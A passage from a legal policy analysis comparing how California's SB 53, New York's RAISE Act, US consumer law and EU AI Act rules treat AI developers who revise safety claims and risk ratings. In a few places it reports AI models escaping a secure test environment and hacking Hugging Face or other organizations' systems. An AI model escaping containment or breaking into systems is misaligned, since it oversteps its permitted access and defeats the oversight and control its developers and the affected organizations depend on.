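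Karnofsky and his critics differ most sharply over whether blame is useful. Karnofsky thinks it is harmful to make people afraid to admit mistakes or change things that don't work, and he wanted readers to judge each change on its merits. thezvi answered that public anger was what had enforced the promise, and that if nobody objects when a company drops a commitment, its next one will mean little. He nonetheless thanked Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he thought showed more integrity than quietly breaking the promise later.

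Both have a point, and lawmakers face the same difficulty. Whatever makes a statement hard to abandon also gives people a reason to believe it. A rule that removed every penalty for changing a promise would make revision easy but promises nearly worthless. Lawmakers may be able to allow revision and keep promises credible by punishing companies that conceal a change and sparing those that announce one early, which is close to how thezvi treated Anthropic.

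The case only partly supports the third view. The account of distorted incentives comes largely from Anthropic, which had an interest in justifying its decision to drop a burdensome promise. But a company gains little by admitting that it was under pressure to understate its risks, so that part of the account is more believable. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August 2026, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument, but the cybersecurity incidents behind the change might have forced it to do so under the old policy too.

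Version 3.0 also loosened a promise, and the reasons for delaying that kind of revision may not apply to a corrected test result. Even if competitors make a company slow to change a promise, its lawyers could be the reason it is slow to publish a bad test result. The case also doesn't show that the law had no influence, since California had already enacted SB 53 by then.

### Where the three views part

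The three views disagree about three matters that evidence could help settle:

1. What the rules punish. The chilling-effect view needs rules under which a changed statement is more dangerous to the company than an unchanged one. If the law penalizes companies for leaving a false or outdated claim in place, and treats an honest change leniently, the second view has the better case. The third view requires only that the likely penalties be small compared with the cost of lost sales or a delayed model.

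2. What firms did in comparable settings. Companies that sell shares to the public have long faced lawsuits over misleading statements. If legal exposure discourages revision, they should have become slower or vaguer when it rose and more forthcoming when it fell. If exposure prompts revision, those most at risk of a lawsuit should have released bad news earlier. The third view predicts that changes in the law made little difference, and that the timing of bad news depended on things like competition and managers' careers.

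3. What AI developers have done. Under the first view, revisions should have become later or less specific as the new laws took effect, especially revisions that admit to more risk. Under the second, corrections should have come sooner and in more detail, above all where a law requires them. If the law matters little, revisions should follow new models, incidents and rivals' decisions, and should look much the same whether or not a legal duty applies.

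## Whether US AI laws penalize a changed statement

The forum commenter who feared that SB 53 would silence developers was referring to its ban on misleading statements. That ban is only a few lines long and exempts honest, reasonable mistakes. Other provisions let a developer change its safety framework as long as it publishes and explains the change. The law does much less about a developer that leaves an outdated claim on its website.

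### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers," meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer." Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but could not be fined under the bill.

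SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The law therefore doesn't apply to what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT and self-harm, the subject of the Raine family's lawsuit.

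A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside testing and the process for updating the framework itself. The state doesn't set the thresholds or choose the safeguards. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate." If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification for the change.

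When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the release date. It can do this in a system card. The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could later ask for it to find out what the company knew at the time.

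Developers also use their models internally, often before release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choice, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The statute lets the office share reports of incidents and of employees' concerns with other agencies, but it doesn't give the office permission to share the summaries. A developer can therefore be fairly candid with the office, but it could also tell the office that a risk had risen without changing its public rating.

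The ban on misleading statements covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer that honestly believed its model was harmless could still be liable if it had skipped an obvious test.

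The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

### What legislators softened

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. Before a hearing in September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes legislators had made to address opponents' concerns. They had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They had also replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with the confidential summaries, added the good-faith exception, limited some types of reportable incidents to those causing actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI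 Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The loss of the audits may have mattered more than the lower fine, the most noticeable of these changes. In the worked example, a $10 million fine would have added only $900,000 to the expected cost of silence, too little to make the developer revise its statement. Audits that doubled the chance of discovery were enough to make it revise, even with the lower fine. Actual fines could be larger than in the example, since the limit applies to each violation and a company may repeat the same false claim in several documents. The audits would also have checked compliance with the law, and might not have uncovered every outdated claim.

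The good-faith exception probably makes developers more willing to revise their statements. A developer that raised a rating in August can admit that its lower rating in February was wrong and still avoid a fine, provided the February rating was honest and reasonable at the time. Without the exception, the developer might have had to prove that the February rating was correct. The exception removes much of the danger that worried the forum commenter, but only under SB 53.

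The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for at least 60 days to fix a violation before the state could impose a penalty, and objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error." Legislators did not add this "right to cure." It would have given companies a safe way to correct a misleading claim, but it would also have let them leave the claim in place until the attorney general complained. The same groups objected that a developer might not know all the facts about an incident within SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline, but the law lets a developer that learns more file an amended report.

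Anthropic supported the bill and already published most of what it would require. The company told legislators that without such a law, competition could give developers growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. This is a version of the view that law prompts disclosure.

### Raising a risk estimate

Suppose a large developer rates the risk that its model could help someone build a biological weapon as "very low" in March. After new tests in June, it concludes that the risk is moderate and publishes the higher rating. Nothing in SB 53 penalizes the change. The attorney general could win a fine over the March rating only if that rating was materially misleading and the good-faith exception did not protect it.

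The developer still takes some risk by publishing. The June rating might prompt the attorney general to investigate what the company knew in March. It is also unclear who would have to prove good faith. The statute assigns the burden of proof in whistleblower cases, but not in cases about misleading statements. Records of the March tests would be the developer's best defense, which is consistent with Kierans and colleagues' argument about documentation.

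But SB 53 also does little to make the developer publish in June. The developer must publish assessment results when it releases a new or substantially modified model. If the model is already on the market and hasn't changed, the developer can wait for its next release. The 30-day deadline may not apply either, because it covers changes to the framework, and a new rating may not change the framework.

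A developer could make faster updates a legal obligation by promising them in its framework, but a cautious lawyer might advise against the promise for that reason. Companies can put their more ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy and keep a separate document for legal compliance, as Anthropic does.

### Loosening a promise

SB 53 deals most directly with promises in the framework. Suppose a framework promises outside testing before every major release. If the developer releases a model without that testing, it could be fined for violating its own framework. But it can legally skip the testing if it first amends the framework to make testing optional, then publishes the amendment and a justification within 30 days.

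The state doesn't have to approve the amendment, and the justification doesn't have to be convincing. A knowingly false justification might violate the ban on misleading statements, but "our competitors don't do this" could be true and sufficient. The 30 days appear to run from the change, so a developer might act on the looser rule for several weeks before anyone outside the company learned of it.

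This arrangement favors a company that openly changes its promise over one that quietly breaks it, a preference thezvi also expressed. It also gives companies less admirable incentives to loosen a promise shortly before it becomes inconvenient and to promise little in the first place, since a developer can't be fined for breaking a commitment it never made.

The statute doesn't define a "material modification," so the developer must first judge whether a change is material. Anthropic's April 2026 edits show how hard that can be. Publishing and explaining any doubtful change is the safest course and takes little effort, so in this case the fear of a fine should lead to more disclosure.

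SB 53 probably doesn't apply if a chief executive sincerely says in an interview that the company will double its spending on safety research and the company later drops the plan. The statement was not false when the executive made it, and the duty to comply covers only the framework, not promises made elsewhere.

### Leaving an outdated claim online

Suppose a developer has stated on its website since January that its filters block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. In May its researchers find an easy way around the filters. The claim was reasonable in January but is now misleading, and the company leaves it up.

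SB 53 prohibits *making* a misleading statement, and the exception depends on whether the statement "was made in good faith." On the most natural reading, a developer that leaves an old page alone hasn't made a new statement, and no provision expressly requires it to correct the page. The attorney general could argue that a company makes a claim afresh each day it keeps it on a website it controls, and could cite the legislature's instruction that courts construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. That argument might succeed, but it is a less certain basis for a fine than a new lie.

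The same reading would protect a claim that was wrong from the start, if the developer had good reason to believe it. SB 53 does not expressly require developers to correct or update ordinary public statements, and its annual review covers only the framework.

The developer's legal position worsens if anyone at the company repeats the claim after May, because a new system card or interview would be a new statement, and the company could hardly call it honest. A lawyer might therefore advise everyone at the company to stop mentioning the filters. That would avoid a new violation, but the website would still mislead visitors.

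### How California would find out

Even a clear violation will go unpunished if the state never learns of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

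The whistleblower provisions partly make up for this. They protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, the people most likely to notice that a public claim has gone out of date. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and send them monthly updates on its investigation. It must generally share the complaints with its officers and directors every quarter, which makes it harder for executives to say they didn't know.

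An employee is protected only if they reasonably believe that the information reveals a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Someone who reports only that a web page is out of date may not qualify. These provisions do not protect outside testers, because legislators removed contractors from them.

SB 53's duty to report incidents has gaps too. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, considered this a mistake. Under the statute, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only in narrower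 circumstances.

OpenAI disclosed the hack, and eight states later cited its admissions when they sued the company. This suggests that the law does not always reward candor. OpenAI might have faced worse accusations if it had hidden the incident, but the lawsuits may still discourage rivals from making similar disclosures.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents while developers are still training or evaluating a model. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might also be necessary.

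More monitoring would give developers more to disclose and make it harder for them to claim they didn't know an old statement had become wrong. But neither of OpenAI's reported requests would require a developer to correct its published assessment after finding a problem.

California had little enforcement history to guide developers by the end of 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) wrote that November that the state was still beginning implementation and had choices to make about how detailed frameworks should be. No fine under SB 53 had become widely known by early December, although outsiders had complained that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke the law. An investigation could have been under way without the public's knowledge. Until the attorney general brings a case, developers' lawyers have to guess how strictly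 the state will read words like "misleading" and "reasonable."

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sought broader powers. In December he and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to slow the development of AI (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that the bill would require independent verification of monthly safety reports. If the bill passed, the companies it covers would have a regular occasion to revise an assessment, even without a new model to release.

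### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

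The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended text, copies most of the California provisions that affect revisions. It has the same annual review, the same 30-day deadline for explaining a material change, and the same ban on misleading statements with the same good-faith exception. The three cases would therefore come out much as they do in California. The main differences are these:

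| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail," how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
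| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
| Power to write further rules | Limited | Broad |

The words "in detail" could matter more than the higher fine, because they give New York a better legal basis for objecting to a vague framework. The state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that the department may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Neither statute expressly requires prompt updates to ordinary risk statements, but the department could use its rulemaking power to require them.

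New York's handling of confidential summaries may make developers more guarded. The office that receives the summaries may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue for fines. If a developer tells the office about a growing risk while publishing an old, lower rating, its summary could give the attorney general useful evidence against it. The developer could avoid the inconsistency by updating the public rating or by writing a blander summary.

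Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Broken safety promises as deception

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave other laws in force, including older laws against deceiving consumers, which treat an outdated claim more harshly.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so an honest mistake can violate Section 5 even if the good-faith exception in SB 53 might excuse it.

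The test also concerns what consumers understand when they see the claim. In the example of the failed filters, a business that reads the January claim in June and then buys the product has been misled, even though the claim was accurate in January. A developer that relied on the gap in SB 53 and left the page unchanged would still risk liability under consumer law. It could end that risk for sales to new customers by correcting the page.

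The closest precedents for loosened promises concern privacy. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. It rented the information anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new policy to data it had already collected. In 2004 the FTC accused it of deceiving customers and treating them unfairly, and the company settled. The case suggests that a company can usually change a promise for the future but still has obligations to people who relied on the old one. An AI developer that sold year-long contracts by promising a particular safeguard would be in a similar position if it dropped the safeguard after three months.

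A raised risk rating is much harder to challenge as deceptive, because it warns customers. But it can help prove that the earlier, lower rating misled them, and good faith is a weaker defense under consumer law than under SB 53. Developers therefore have more reason under consumer law to fear that raising a rating will be treated as an admission.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. States can often act faster. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's laws on unfair competition and false advertising. Judges may count each misleading communication as a separate violation, and the maximum penalties for 400 violations would equal the $1 million limit in SB 53. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties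 of $1,250 per violation, about $302 million in total, against a company that had misled people about the risks of its pelvic mesh.

Private customers can also sue under these California laws if they lost money or property because of the deception. The states now suing OpenAI are making a similar argument about its pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. To win, they will have to show more than a change of plans. They might argue that OpenAI never intended to keep the pledge, or that it let customers go on believing the pledge after abandoning it.

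Consumer law also has limits. A business buying software to draft emails may not care about a biological-weapons rating on page 150 of a system card, so the rating may not be material to its purchase. Courts also tend to dismiss phrases like "we take safety seriously" as sales talk that nobody relies on. An essay about the future of AI may count as political speech, which the Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Developers can therefore reduce their legal risk by making vaguer claims as well as by correcting old ones.

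### The White House accord and federal preemption

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's choice to work with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

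*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding" and says it leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms less generously: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) gives the deadline for minimum internal control standards as January 31, 2027.

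A voluntary accord doesn't penalize anyone for changing a risk statement, but the audits could encourage revision by making outdated claims easier to discover. How much they help will depend on whether the auditors compare a company's public claims with its internal results, and whom they tell about any differences. If they report only to the board, directors will find it harder to claim they didn't know, but the public may learn nothing. The deadlines are also specific public promises, so a company that advertised its audits and then failed to hire an auditor could face the same kind of deception claim as one that dropped a safeguard.

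The administration has also tried to limit state regulation. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard," and a later White House policy framework calls for *preemption*, in which federal law would override state law. In April 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the California and New York laws could be prime targets. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. That would take an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. In November, Ziosi still treated SB 53 as a working law that could inform federal policy.

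The effect of federal preemption on revisions would depend on which state laws it displaced. A federal law that displaced only state rules written for AI developers would remove the duty to publish and explain a loosened framework, along with SB 53's good-faith exception for honest mistakes. General consumer-protection laws would probably survive, so developers could still face lawsuits over misleading safety claims.

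## Whether EU law penalizes a changed statement

EU law mostly regulates what a developer tells the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, whereas the California and New York laws mostly regulate what a developer publishes. Under the EU rules, a developer that finds a problem often has to revise its confidential report to the AI Office but may be able to leave its public statements unchanged.

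### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk." These are roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could do serious damage across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the SB 53 threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

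*Article 55*, as reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, requires a developer to test its model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model against cyberattacks and report serious incidents "without undue delay." It must send these reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, but Article 55 doesn't require it to tell the public anything.

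Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers must also keep technical documentation, including test results, up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build products on a model current information about its capabilities and limitations, so these companies may learn of a new weakness before ordinary users do. The public is entitled only to a summary of the content used for training.

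Officials who receive this information must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*. They can still issue warnings and can share information with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential. A developer can therefore admit a problem to the AI Office with less fear that its rivals or customers will read about it.

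### Fines and the first enforcement steps

*Article 101* of the Act lets the European Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, or gives misleading information when the Commission asks for it. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million.

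In the earlier worked example, a fine had to exceed $100 million before the developer would revise its claim. The AI Act's maximum fine exceeds that for any company with a turnover above about $3.3 billion. But Article 101 covers breaches of the Act and information given to the Commission. It doesn't cover a misleading blog post, so the fine does little to make a developer correct one.

If a developer tells the AI Office in March that a risk is "very low" and raises the rating in June, the Commission can't fine it for the change alone. The Commission would have to find that in March the developer deliberately or carelessly broke a rule or gave a misleading answer to a request. A developer that was careful but wrong therefore has a defense, even though the Act has no express good-faith exception like California's. The Commission must also consider how long a violation lasted when it sets the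 fine, so a developer that was careless in March has a reason to correct itself in June rather than wait until December.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems but left Articles 53, 55, 78 and 101 unchanged. It also gave the AI Office new powers over products, such as chatbots, whose maker developed the underlying model. The office can inspect the maker's premises in the EU, and it must publish any decision that finds a violation.

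The AI Office has had enforcement powers over the models themselves since August 2, 2026. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and will use formal powers when those are not enough. It can demand information, test a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn. The dialogues let a developer correct a mistake without a formal accusation, but the public may never learn of the mistake.

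The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than thirty recipients. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

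The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organizations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews, says the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. No fine was widely known by early December.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. But Article 55 refers to risks from a model's "development," and the code of practice covers a model's whole life, including before release. If the Act does not cover such incidents, EU law will have a gap much like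 the one in SB 53.

### When the code of practice requires a revision

The Act's duties are general, and the code of practice gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. A developer that hasn't signed must show the AI Office another adequate way of complying.

The code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has separate rules for a developer's safety framework and for its Model Reports. Once a signatory has a model on the market, it must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. Such grounds include a serious incident, a near miss, or a safeguard that has become much less effective. The assessment must list any times the company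 departed from its framework and explain why.

If its framework needs changing, a signatory must update it "without undue delay" and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the new version. Each update must include a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. Even small edits require this explanation, so a signatory can't avoid it by calling a change immaterial, as it might in California.

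The Model Report is more important for risk ratings. Before releasing a model, the developer must explain in the report why it considers the risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. A developer might write that its conclusion about biological weapons depends on its filters blocking nearly all dangerous requests. Naming the evidence that would change its mind will make it harder for the developer to dismiss that evidence later.

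A signatory must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's reasoning. For example, one of the listed conditions may have come true, or the model may have gained abilities from further training or new tools. An incident or near miss can also be grounds, even if it involved a rival's similar model. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, other signatories may have had to reconsider their own reports.

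Under the code, developers must also update the Model Report if a more realistic test, like the one that lowered GPT-4o's self-harm score, shows that an earlier assessment of a systemic risk was materially inaccurate.

The deadlines depend on what prompted the revision:

- After discovering a problem, the developer must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time."
- If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update before it releases the change.
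- For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behavior haven't changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. The code also exempts some models that are about as safe as one the developer has already assessed.

The developer must send the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. It can send the full version up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. These limits are less strict than they look, because the developer's lawyers could spend weeks on a draft before it is approved, and the code doesn't specify how many weeks are reasonable.

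Bad news is much more likely than good news to require an early update. If new tests suggest that a model is riskier than its developer thought, and this weakens the case for releasing it, the developer can't wait for the six-month report. If the tests suggest that the model is safer, the developer can usually wait, because the results don't undermine that case.

A signatory must report its model's involvement in a serious incident within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The initial report can leave gaps if the company says what it doesn't yet know. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Because revision is a normal part of this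 process, a changed account is less likely to look like an admission of fault.

The code's preamble also states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing." This addresses the fear behind the chilling-effect view, but only for incident reports, not for updated Model Reports or public statements. A voluntary code also can't stop an American plaintiff's lawyer from quoting an incident report to a jury.

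### How the public version can fall behind

Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2027. It says on its website and in its Model Report that its filters block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. In June its researchers find an easy way around the filters. The developer rewrites its Model Report, approves the new version on July 1 and sends it to the AI Office by July 8, but it doesn't change the website.

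The company may not have violated the code. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports, and of updates to them, only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks." The company could argue, sometimes correctly, that announcing the weakness would help criminals and that its customers can't repair the filters anyway. Even when the company must publish a summary, it can keep the summary general and omit anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code sets no deadline for publishing the summary.

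The AI Office would know about the problem and could press the company to correct its website. It might disagree that silence was safer, since hospitals and foreign governments may be relying on the old claim. But an official would first have to compare the website with the confidential report and decide the difference was worth pursuing.

An outside tester might expose the old claim sooner. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules for publishing findings, and normally can't delay publication more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. An evaluator who told the company about the same weakness in mid-June could publish by the end of July. Mätzler notes that the AI Office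 has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Because these measures make discovery more likely, they may do more to keep public statements accurate than the code's publication rule.

Other laws still apply to the website. EU consumer law bans misleading claims much as the FTC's deception policy does, and repeating the claim after June could also violate SB 53.

Some companies may write one safety framework for both jurisdictions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample for developers to adapt, draws mainly on the EU code but also on SB 53, and has a section on updating Model Reports. A developer that published such a framework in California would have to comply with it there. If it promised to update its Model Report after every near miss and then didn't, California's attorney general might be able to fine it, even if it had made the promise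 to satisfy the EU code.

An accurate confidential report also makes it riskier for a developer to stay silent publicly, because the report could reach a court. Article 78 restricts what officials do with the report, but it doesn't expressly bar a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy. The July update would then show that the company knew in June that its public claim was wrong.

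The code makes it difficult for a developer worried about this to write a vague Model Report. The report must contain all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer can be vaguer in public, where the code calls for only a high-level summary.

### The new product liability rules

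The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 and gave member states until December 9, 2026, to update their national laws. The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. Models already on sale by then generally remain under the 1985 version, although a large enough update might count as a new product.

The revised directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to some kinds of property and data. Businesses can't use it to recover their own losses. The directive therefore suits a case like the Raines' much better than a dispute over a biological-weapons rating, where the injured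 person would have to connect an attack to a defect in the model.

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product.

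If a developer advertises that its chatbot reliably recognizes suicidal users, a court may hold the chatbot to a higher standard than if the developer had said that detection often fails. A figure deep in a system card would probably carry less weight than an advertisement. Warnings also give a developer limited protection, because under the directive's preamble they can't by themselves make a defective product safe. A developer therefore couldn't escape liability by publishing a very high risk rating and selling the model unchanged.

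The directive also makes it easier for claimants to get evidence. If they present enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That could include internal tests, changelogs and Model Reports. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective.

A court must also presume a defect if the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. Breaking the voluntary code probably wouldn't trigger the presumption by itself. Courts will have to decide which of the AI Act's duties count as safety requirements. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely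 caused the harm. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### Whether a published revision helps in court

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January 2027 and says that it handles conversations about self-harm safely. A user is hurt in April. In June the company revises its statement to admit that the chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations. Another user is hurt in September.

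The revision helps the April claimant show that the claim is plausible, which the claimant must do to obtain the company's internal records. It is also some evidence that the chatbot was defective. Under the directive, a court can't find a product defective solely because the company later released a better version. That rule resembles Rule 407, but it doesn't keep the later version out of evidence, and it doesn't address a company's revisions to its description of the product.

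For the September claimant, the result depends on whether the company also fixed the chatbot. If it did, the injury may never happen. If it only published the warning, the claimant can argue that the company failed to supply a safety update it could have supplied. If the lack of that update caused the defect, the directive doesn't let the company escape liability by showing that its software was safe at release.

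Keeping the June tests private wouldn't have helped the company much in September either. In many countries, a company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. A chatbot that runs on the company's own servers stays under its control, so the company can hardly argue in September that nobody could have discovered a defect it found in June. A court could order it to disclose the June tests even if it had not published them.

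A revision also creates less legal risk for a developer under the directive than in the Raine case, where proof of OpenAI's knowledge could increase the damages. The directive doesn't require proof of knowledge and compensates victims for the harm they suffered, so a revision that shows when the developer knew of a risk adds less to a claim. Knowledge could matter more in a separate negligence claim under national law.

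Publishing a revised statement somewhat increases a company's legal risk over past injuries, but it can reduce the risk from future ones if the company also fixes the product. The directive gives developers a stronger reason to repair the product than to correct what they have said about it. Courts have not yet applied the new rules to an AI model, and their early decisions about what counts as a defect could change these incentives.

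### The three systems compared

The table covers large developers. The EU column combines the AI Act with the code of practice and leaves out incident reports and product liability.

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Framework: doubts about its adequacy or the company's compliance, or 12 months. Model Report: new evidence that undermines the case for release, a material change to the model, or six months for the most capable models | Annual framework review, a material change to the framework, or release of a new or substantially modified model | Same as California |
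| Deadline | Five business days after the company approves an update; before release for deliberate changes to a model that require a new report | 30 days to publish a material framework change; assessment results by the release date | Same as California |
| Audience | AI Office; the public gets a summary only where systemic risk makes it necessary | Public; the state gets confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California, but the office that receives the summaries may share them with the attorney general |
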